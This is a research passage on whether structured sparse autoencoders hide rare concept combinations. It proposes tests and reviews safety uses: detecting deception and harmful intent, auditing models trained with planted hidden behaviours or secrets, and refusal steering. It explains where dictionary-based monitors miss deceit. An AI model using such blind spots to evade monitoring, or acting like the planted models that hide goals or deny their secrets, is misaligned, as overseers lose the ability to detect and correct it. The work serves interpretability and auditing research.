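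Training may also avoid the planted conflicts by rearranging the concepts. One remedy is to plant more concepts than the design can represent without conflict. A KronSAE with 64 heads of 4 by 4 has 1,024 latents, but the earlier limit of seven concepts per head means it can freely combine at most 448. If 500 concepts occur independently, at least one head must have a conflict.

Another remedy is to identify, after training, which concepts ended up in conflicting positions, then generate new inputs that contain them together. The test should compare these inputs with others that contain equally unfamiliar but allowed pairs, because *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that inputs unlike the training data need more active latents and often have larger reconstruction errors.

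*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a toolkit for generating such data. Its standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, of which 10,880 belong to 128 trees. A child occurs only with its parent, and siblings never occur together. H-SAE makes the same two assumptions, so anyone testing whether it hides sibling features has to turn off the rule that keeps siblings apart.

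One study trained several SAE designs with 4,096 latents and measured how accurately each latent's activity matched the presence of its closest feature. The best design, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an average F1 score of about 0.88, while logistic regression on the activations reached 0.974. The design with the best reconstruction, which selects latents one at a time, recovered features poorly. When the features overlapped more, its explained variance rose while its recovery got worse.

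Chanin used the same data to create tasks that test for combinations of features, such as whether features 17 and 1,098 are both present. As a control, other tasks test for features so rare that the dictionary probably doesn't contain them. When classifiers could use 16 latents, nearly every SAE identified single features with over 99 percent accuracy, even though the average cosine similarity between atoms and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A test for hidden concepts should therefore also score the best single latent.

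KronSAE's synthetic experiment measured whether its atoms reflect the correlations in the data, but not whether the dictionary still recovers excluded pairs. A planted test can show that a constraint causes a particular failure, but not how often real networks produce the planted combination. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that real activations may also have properties nobody has thought to model.

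### Comparing probes on the activation, the code and the error

A researcher can use labelled text to test for a specific concept in a real network. In the steps below, $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error.

1. Collect texts with and without the concept, including the suspected combination. For French contracts, this means French contracts, English contracts and other French texts.
2. Using the same examples, train one linear probe on the activation $x$, one on the code $z$ and one on the error $e$.
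3. Compare their accuracy on French texts alone.
4. Do the same for a flat SAE of equal width and sparsity.

The training examples should include French contracts because linear probes can fail on new combinations of familiar features (*Stop Probing, Start Coding*, 2026).

| Activation | Code | Error | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | The code contains the concept |
| High | Low | High | The dictionary has left the concept out |
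| High | High | High | The code contains the concept, perhaps at the wrong strength |
| Low | Any | Any | The network may not represent the concept linearly at this layer |

A high score on the error alone means little. If an SAE reconstructs "contract" at strength 1.9 instead of 2, the error contains 0.1 of that direction on every contract. This can be enough for a perfect probe if the rest of the error varies little in that direction. To measure how much is missing, take the direction $p$ of the probe on the activation and split its response:

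$$p \cdot x = p \cdot \hat{x} + p \cdot e .$$

Here the error accounts for 5 percent of the response.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the errors of flat SAEs contain much predictable structure. They studied public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear function of the activation predicted 15 to 72 percent of the variance in the error vector. Another linear fit predicted 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the error's squared length. Some directions are therefore consistently harder for an SAE to reconstruct than others.

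The part of the error that no linear map predicts seems less likely to contain missing concepts. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs separately on the linearly predictable and unpredictable parts, the SAE for the unpredictable part reconstructed worse and had less interpretable latents. As dictionaries grew, the unpredictable part also stayed about the same size in the middle layers they examined.

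Errors remain large in more recent work. With 64 active latents, the standard SAEs in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* left 12 to 33 percent of content variance unexplained, depending on the model. Shi and colleagues caution against comparing such figures across papers, because some measure unexplained variance and others measure the share of a model's computation that passes through the errors.

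Flat SAEs also normally show a gap between the activation and the code. Chanin reports that *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that probes on SAE latents did worse than logistic regression on activations when data were scarce, labels were noisy or the test texts differed from the training texts. A constraint may have hidden a concept if the gap is larger for the structured dictionary than for a flat SAE.

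If it is, the next step is to find the cause. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* keeps an SAE's atoms fixed and replaces its encoder with an algorithm that solves for a sparse code on each input. For a structured dictionary, the researcher can run such an algorithm twice, with and without the constraint:

- If the concept returns while the constraint still applies, the encoder was at fault.
- If it returns only without the constraint, the constraint excluded it.
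- If it does not return at all, the dictionary probably lacks a suitable atom.

A missing atom could still be a result of the constraint, which may have changed what training learned. Only retraining can settle that.

### Retraining with new seeds and a shuffled structure

Training starts from random weights, and a *seed* determines which ones. To separate the effect of the constraint from that of chance:

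1. Train several flat and several structured SAEs on the same data with different seeds.
2. Shuffle the positions of the latents in a trained structured dictionary, keep the sizes of the groups and train it again.
3. In every dictionary, find the latent that best detects the concept on ordinary examples, and record how often it fires on the suspected combination.

The shuffle has to come after the first training run, because positions in an untrained KronSAE are interchangeable and shuffling them has the same effect as choosing a new seed. If the concept returns after the shuffle, its original position probably caused it to be lost. If the shuffled dictionary performs just as well overall, the original arrangement probably reveals little about the network.

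Several seeds are necessary because even flat SAEs differ widely from one seed to another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M from different seeds, using the same data in the same order. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder row and its atom both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other SAE. The two SAEs shared only 42 percent of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent.

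Across nine runs with different seeds on the smaller model, about 35 percent of a dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries. Many of these unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. A researcher using a different seed could have missed this latent even if the dictionary had no structural constraint.

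In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a latent's atom had a close match in about 75 percent of the other runs. This rate is higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the study compared only the atoms. About 52 percent of latents reappeared in almost every run, and 10 percent in almost none. Longer training reduced the share that reappeared in almost none, but that share levelled off at about 8 percent after ten billion tokens.

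The unstable latents still covered nearly the same subspace in every run. A concept without its own latent may therefore be present as a mixture of other latents, and a probe on the whole code could still detect it. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, so stability also passed the check that interpretability scores failed.

Researchers can use these rates to decide how many runs they need. Suppose a flat SAE has a latent for the concept in 75 percent of runs. If the constraint made no difference, a single structured SAE would still lack that latent 25 percent of the time, but five structured SAEs would all lack it only about 0.1 percent of the time. A hard constraint can hide the same concept in every run, so agreement between structured runs is not evidence that they are correct.

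### What a flat reference can miss

All four tests use a flat SAE for comparison, but a flat SAE can also lack the concept. It can absorb or merge concepts, and it tends to miss rare ones. In a second version of the synthetic test described earlier, Korznikov and colleagues let the frequencies of the 3,200 features vary widely. Four SAE designs without hard structural constraints each explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were common.

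A larger flat SAE does not fully solve this problem. Engels and colleagues found that large SAEs reconstruct mostly the same tokens poorly as small ones do. Dorrell shows that even an optimal flat dictionary can leave a concept in its reconstruction error if the concept varies widely while each latent is off. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no method that learns only from reconstruction can reliably separate two concepts that always occur together in the data. Labelled or synthetic examples in which only one of the two concepts occurs can reveal that they have been merged.

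### An invented case in which the tests disagree

The numbers in this example are invented. As in the earlier tree example, "contract" is a child of "formal tone", and one contract in 20 is casual. A researcher wants to know whether the tree hides the "contract" concept on casual contracts.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Counting excluded supports | The fitted tree excludes 30% of tokens, and a random tree excludes 99% |
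| Planted data | When the child occurs without its parent, its latent fires on 8% of inputs in the tree and 91% in the flat SAE |
| Probes on casual texts (ROC-AUC) | Activation 0.97, code 0.95, error 0.64 |
| Retraining, five runs each | The "contract" latent fires on 4–9% of casual contracts in the tree and 84–90% in the flat SAE |

The planted data and the retraining suggest that the tree hides the concept, but the probe on the code detects it almost as well as the probe on the activation. When single latents are probed on casual texts, the "contract" latent scores 0.53, barely above chance, while a latent for promises between friends scores 0.90. The results differ because the code does contain the concept, but in a latent where the researcher would not have looked.

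To check whether the tree made the "contract" latent miss casual contracts, the researcher moves "contract" to the root and retrains. The latent now fires on 82 to 88 percent of casual contracts, so its link to "formal tone" caused the misses.

The 30 percent from the support count is misleading, because most conflicts in a sample of the excluded tokens come from absorption in the flat SAE. The network represents the child without its parent, as it does for the casual contracts, on only 4 percent of all tokens.

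Whether the tree needs changing depends on how it will be used. A classifier trained on the whole code would work almost as well as one trained on the activations, but a monitor that reads only the "contract" latent would miss more than nine in ten casual contracts.

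## Safety-relevant concepts: hidden or easier to find

A monitor that misses casual contracts does little harm, but researchers also hope to use sparse dictionaries to detect an intention to deceive a user or to help with a crime, and missing one of these matters much more. A structured dictionary could make these intentions harder to find by excluding the combinations in which they appear. It could also make them easier to find, because some structures reduce absorption and others make large dictionaries practical.

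### Why training neglects rare combinations

Some safety-relevant states may be unusual combinations of ordinary concepts. A helpful tone is common in a chat model, and deceit is common in fiction and news reports, but a helpful tone combined with an intent to deceive the user should be rare. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models with planted behaviours, and several of those behaviours are unusual combinations of this kind. One is to give exclusively positive feedback, but only to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Another is to embed messages about AI welfare in the output, but only when the task appears to be generating synthetic data.

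Suppose such a combination occurs on one token in a million and a structured dictionary cannot represent it. Let the extra error on that token equal half the average variance of the activations. The average loss then rises by

$$\frac{0.5}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.0000005 .$$

A dictionary that explains 80 percent of the variance has a normalised loss of 0.2, so the exclusion raises the loss by one part in 400,000. A latent that reduces the error by 1 percent of the variance on one token in 10,000 lowers the loss by twice that amount. The combination also appears in only about one training batch in 244, with 4,096 tokens per batch.

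If a structure adapts to which concepts commonly occur together, excluding rare combinations causes the fewest conflicts. In a 2 by 2 Kronecker head, for example, two diagonally opposite latents cannot be active without a third. The table compares the three ways of arranging four concepts in this head, using invented counts of conflicts per million tokens.

| Pairs on the diagonals | Conflicts |
|---|---|
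| helpful tone and instructions; deceit and fiction | 2,000 + 300 = 2,300 |
| helpful tone and fiction; instructions and deceit | 200 + 2 = 202 |
| helpful tone and deceit; instructions and fiction | 1 + 50 = 51 |

The last arrangement has the fewest conflicts, but it is the one that cannot cleanly represent a deceitful answer in a helpful tone. Trees carry a similar risk. If most deceit in the training text occurs in stories, "deceit" may become a child of "fiction" and fail to activate in a real conversation, as in the example of the contract without formal tone.

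Flat dictionaries also miss rare concepts. Korznikov and colleagues found this in a synthetic test with unequal feature frequencies, where the rarest features occurred on about one input in 316,000. The Matryoshka SAE's soft structure helped slightly with features of medium frequency, but the SAE missed some of the most common ones.

### How structure could help

Absorption can stop a broad warning latent from firing on cases it should catch. Suppose a monitor reads a latent for "deceit", and a sample has 1,000 tokens that involve deceit, including 600 in phishing emails and one in a helpful answer. In the flat dictionary, a latent for phishing emails has absorbed the broad concept, so the "deceit" latent misses those 600 tokens. The structured dictionary prevents this absorption, but its "deceit" latent doesn't fire when the tone is helpful, so it misses the token in the helpful answer.

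| Dictionary | Phishing (600) | Other deceit (399) | Helpful answer (1) | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | missed | caught | caught | 400 |
| Structured | caught | caught | missed | 999 |

The structured dictionary is much better by this count, but it misses the case that may matter most to someone auditing a chat model. The flat dictionary's gap is also easier to fix, because a researcher who finds the phishing latent can add it to the monitor.

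Matryoshka training reduces absorption without forbidding any combination of features, so a hard constraint is not required. It is unknown whether this reduction carries over from spelling and word families to deceit.

Structure might also free up latents for rare concepts. A forum post, *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argues that flat dictionaries use latents for common combinations and leave out some rare features. For example, suppose a dictionary has latents for "French" and "contract" and room for one more, which could represent either "French contract" or the rare concept "threat". Let the directions be perpendicular, all strengths equal 1 and the $\ell_1$ penalty have a weight of 0.1. With ideal activations, the merged latent lowers the loss by about 0.056 on each French contract, and the "threat" latent lowers it by about 0.90 on each threat. The merged latent therefore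 lowers the total loss more if French contracts are more than 16 times as common as threats.

The post proposes a penalty on overlap between atoms, which would discourage merged latents. In a reader's quick trial on a one-layer model, such a penalty lowered the reconstruction score slightly, from 0.846 to 0.828. The trial did not check whether any rare features appeared. Hard exclusions can instead encourage merged latents, since merging is one way for training to get around them.

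Encoders that need less computation allow larger dictionaries, which may cover rarer concepts. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites an estimate by Templeton and colleagues that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens may require a dictionary with a billion latents. For activations with 4,096 entries, a flat encoder of that size needs about 4 trillion multiplications per token, while a single Kronecker grid of 31,623 by 31,623 needs about 260 million. But the decoder still has to store a billion atoms, or about 4 trillion numbers, and a billion training tokens still contain only one example of the concept.

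A constraint that excludes a combination of concepts may still leave both concepts detectable. A Kronecker head can keep both latents of a diagonal pair active by adding a false third one, so a monitor for "deceit" would still work, though a monitor for the third latent would raise a false alarm. The constraints also apply to each token separately. If 190 of a reply's 200 tokens combine deceit with a helpful tone, the "deceit" latent can still fire on the other ten, and a monitor that uses the latent's highest activation in the reply would detect the deceit.

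### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They used flat SAEs from Gemma Scope, both as released and after further training on chat data.

The training set had 4,046 prompts, and a separate set of 3,850 came from other sources. Some harmful requests included wording meant to make the model comply. Some harmless ones contained harmful text but asked only for a simple operation on it, such as counting its words. The separate set used new versions of both kinds of prompt, so a detector had to recognise harmful intent in unfamiliar contexts.

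A linear probe on the raw activations reached a ROC-AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.999 on new kinds. No single SAE latent could fit even the training set well. Probes on about 20 latents fit it, but they were clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. This table shows how much lower these probes scored than probes trained on the raw activations.

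| SAE | Loss on familiar prompts | Loss on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With the original SAE, the loss is about 27 times as large on the new prompts. This is consistent with the concern that a dictionary discards information about unusual combinations even when its architecture allows all of them. But the new prompts also differed from the training set in subject and style, so the test does not isolate the effect of combinations.

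Smith and colleagues offer several explanations, including that harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts and that the dictionary may lack some of the directions that matter. They also mention work by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. After these and similar results, Smith's team gave SAE research a lower priority, although it considered Matryoshka SAEs a promising development. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with a tree, a router or a product-structured encoder.

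The SAEs were more useful for inspecting the data. A latent for question marks showed that only the harmless prompts contained questions, a difference that a probe could have used. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and Engels, 2025) found such flaws with simpler methods as well.

### Audits of models with planted secrets

An auditor does not know in advance what to look for, so a trained probe is less useful and a dictionary should have an advantage. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret (a word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender) but deny knowing it. An auditing model then tried to guess the secret, with or without evidence from ordinary public SAEs.

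Cywiński and colleagues chose which latents to show the auditor by multiplying each latent's average activation by $\log(1/f)$, where $f$ is how often the latent fires in general text. With natural logarithms, a latent with activation 3 that fires on one token in ten scores 6.9, while one with activation 1 that fires on one in a million scores 13.8. This scoring favors rare latents, but it would not favor a rare combination of two common latents, because each is scored separately and gets a low score.

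The SAE evidence improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. Writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model complete it worked better, with a success rate above 90 percent for the instruction and the user's gender.

*AuditBench* reports similar results on a larger scale. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with each model and could use one additional tool. It made 16 attempts per model and tool. With chat alone, it identified 35.5 percent of the planted behaviours. The best tool, which generated many varied prompts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. Ordinary public SAEs helped little overall.

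The SAEs did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, raising the number of successful attempts from 1 to 8 out of 16, but three other tools reached 14 or 15. For the two models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, no tool that reads the model's internals helped, but a tool that made the model write the user's messages succeeded in 15 attempts with one model and 14 with the other.

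The way the agent received the SAE evidence may explain part of this failure. The tool recorded activations on only 50 generic prompts, which may never have involved an Anthropic researcher asking for feedback. It also discarded tokens whose strongest latents had no common theme, because Sheshadri and colleagues considered them likely noise. An unusual combination of concepts could produce the same pattern, so the filter can hide a combination that the dictionary represents correctly.

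### A dictionary with a separate part for the unusual

The strongest evidence that structure can help an audit comes from a dictionary in two parts. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, first train a shared dictionary with 65,536 latents on four reference models. They then audit a new model as follows:

1. Run the reference models on the same text and encode their activations with the shared dictionary.
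2. Fit a linear decoder that predicts the new model's activations from that code.
3. Train a second dictionary on whatever the decoder fails to predict.

The second part can represent only what the shared part leaves over, which is a structural constraint. But latents from both parts can be active together, so the separation still allows combinations of them.

Wu and Che planted three objectives in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, one of which was to promote a fictional dessert brand. They ranked latents by how much more active they were on transcripts that showed the objective than on similar transcripts without it. The top latent in the second dictionary matched the planted objective in all six runs. On Mistral, the best-matching latent ranked 12th in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder (a dictionary shared by two models). Suppressing the six top-ranked directions during generation reduced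 the planted behaviour from 100 percent to zero in both models.

Wu and Che attribute the better ranking to the structure, which puts everyday vocabulary and chat formatting in the shared part, so they no longer compete with the planted objective for latents. But the test was easier than finding one token in a million, because many transcripts showed the objective and the ranking relied on knowing which ones did. The method also misses any behaviour that all the reference models share, because it treats that behaviour as normal and leaves it out of the second part.

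### Changing the data and the loss

Training on more relevant text can also help a dictionary cover rare concepts better, without any structural constraints. Muhamed, Diab and Smith used five example biographies to retrieve 8 million similar tokens from a large collection, then trained existing flat SAEs for the language model Pythia-70M further on these tokens.

They then used the SAEs to remove gender information from a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses and had been trained only on male professors and female nurses. Across the four combinations of gender and profession, the lowest accuracy was 76.0 percent with the general SAEs and 88.5 percent with the specialised ones. Retraining the classifier nearly eliminated this advantage, bringing the figures to 89.0 and 89.5 percent. When the SAEs were an eighth as wide, the advantage remained large after retraining, with 57.1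 percent for the general SAEs and 88.5 percent for the specialised ones.

Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss so that tokens with large errors count for more. If $L_i$ is the loss on token $i$ and there are $N$ tokens, the *tilted* loss is

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\,\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right).$$

This is the ordinary average when $t$ is close to zero, and it approaches the highest loss of any token as $t$ grows. In the earlier example, suppose every token has a loss of 0.2 except the one with the excluded combination, which has a loss of 0.7.

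| Tilt $t$ | Increase in the loss due to the rare combination |
|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.0000005 |
| 20 | 0.0011 |
| 40 | 0.155 |

A tilt of 40 gives the combination a large effect on training, at least in batches that contain it. In a small experiment, tilting reduced the largest errors and slightly increased the average error. However, the tilted loss emphasises every token with a large error, whether or not the error is relevant to safety. Tilting also cannot remove a hard constraint. At best, it changes which combination the architecture excludes.

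Ordinary adjustments to training help as well. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) used synthetic data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Reviving inactive latents, lowering the learning rate over time and retuning the sparsity improved three existing designs, including on the rarest features. The paper's own method, BeFOND, recovered more features than the improved designs at every frequency. The training recipes aimed for different sparsities, so the comparison does not show which change mattered most. A structured dictionary may therefore lack a rare concept because of its training recipe rather than its structure, which is a reason to improve the recipe first.

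*Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also treats safety as a domain of infrequent concepts. It searches for the SAEs whose latents divide that domain most finely, and this search might help researchers choose between structured and flat designs.

### Steering models towards refusal

*Steering* means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Yeon, Cinus and colleagues (2026) used steering in *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* to make models refuse harmful requests more often without refusing harmless ones. They argue that refusal depends on structure spread over many neurons, and that the usual sparsity objective doesn't account for this structure.

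Their dictionary has a soft structure. They build a graph that connects neurons that are often active together, and smooth every atom over it. A standard penalty for this purpose is

$$\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\,(d_a - d_b)^2 ,$$

where $d_a$ and $d_b$ are an atom's entries for neurons $a$ and $b$, and $w_{ab}$ is the strength of the connection between them. The penalty is small if connected neurons have similar entries.

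Adding the graph to an otherwise identical system for Llama-3-8B improved the selective refusal score by 20.1 points on JailbreakBench and 16.8 points on HarmBench. This comparison is unusually direct evidence that structure can help with a safety task.

However, this evidence concerns average refusal rates, and a penalty based on common co-activation could still make some rare concepts harder to represent. Suppose two neurons nearly always rise together, but one rises and the other falls when a model deceives a user. With a connection strength of 1, an atom with entries 0.71 and 0.71 has no penalty, while the atom for deceit, with entries 0.71 and −0.71, has a penalty of 2. Training could still learn the deceit atom if doing so reduced the error enough, but that is unlikely for a rare concept. Yeon and colleagues report gains on several models and attacks, but measuring refusals of known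 kinds of harmful requests does not test whether the dictionary can represent a rare concept like this.

Steering with dictionaries that apparently had no structural constraints has had mixed results. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* found that steering with SAE latents did at least as well as steering without a dictionary, across four models and thirteen attacks. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, steering also made a model more robust but reduced its general performance. The toxicity results for Monet, which has a product structure, also measure average effects.

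### The missing experiment

A limited literature search found no study that plants a safety-relevant combination that a structured dictionary excludes and then checks whether a researcher can still find it.

The closest evidence comes from *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, which tests flat SAEs on combinations of concepts missing from their training data. For example, training might include concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never concept 1 with concept 3. The SAEs failed on the new combinations. Replacing the encoder with a per-input solver did not fix this, but the same solver was nearly perfect when given the true atoms. The main problem was therefore the atoms the SAEs had learned, and nothing in their architecture ruled out the new combinations.

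Researchers could test this directly with the public *AuditBench* models. They could take a model that favours Anthropic researchers and train several structured dictionaries on its conversations. Only some of these dictionaries would place the latents for "Anthropic researcher" and "praise" where they cannot both be active. If investigators found the favouritism less often with those dictionaries than with the other structured ones, and flat dictionaries did no worse than the others, the exclusion would be the likely cause.

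### What a practitioner can justify now

Without that experiment, a structured dictionary is reasonable for exploring a model but a poor basis for declaring it safe, because a latent that stays off may mean either that the concept is absent or that the dictionary cannot show it in that context. Where missing a concept would be serious, practitioners can apply the four tests from the previous section to the combinations that concern them most.

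Practitioners should run a linear probe on the raw activations alongside the dictionary for any concept they can name in advance. The probe does not use the dictionary, so exclusion, absorption and missing atoms cannot affect it. It also adds little computation. For activations with 4,096 entries, a probe needs 4,096 multiplications per token, compared with 67 million for a flat encoder with 16,384 latents.

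Probes can still fail on new combinations of concepts, although the probe for harmful intent did not. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* estimates that linear methods need about 20,000 dimensions and the best nonlinear methods about 920. Most language models have a number of dimensions between these two figures. A probe's training examples should therefore include the concept in unlikely settings, such as deceit in a helpful tone, and practitioners should hold back some of these settings for testing.

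Retrieving relevant text and training the dictionary further on it is also justified, since this helped flat SAEs with both chat data and rare concepts. For a structured dictionary, it also makes the important combinations more common in training, so excluding them increases the loss more.

Rare events also need a second stage of review. If one conversation in a million is dangerous and a probe wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones, it raises about 1,000 false alarms for every real case. The dictionary can help reviewers sort these alarms by showing which other concepts were active, as long as they never dismiss an alarm just because the expected latent was inactive.
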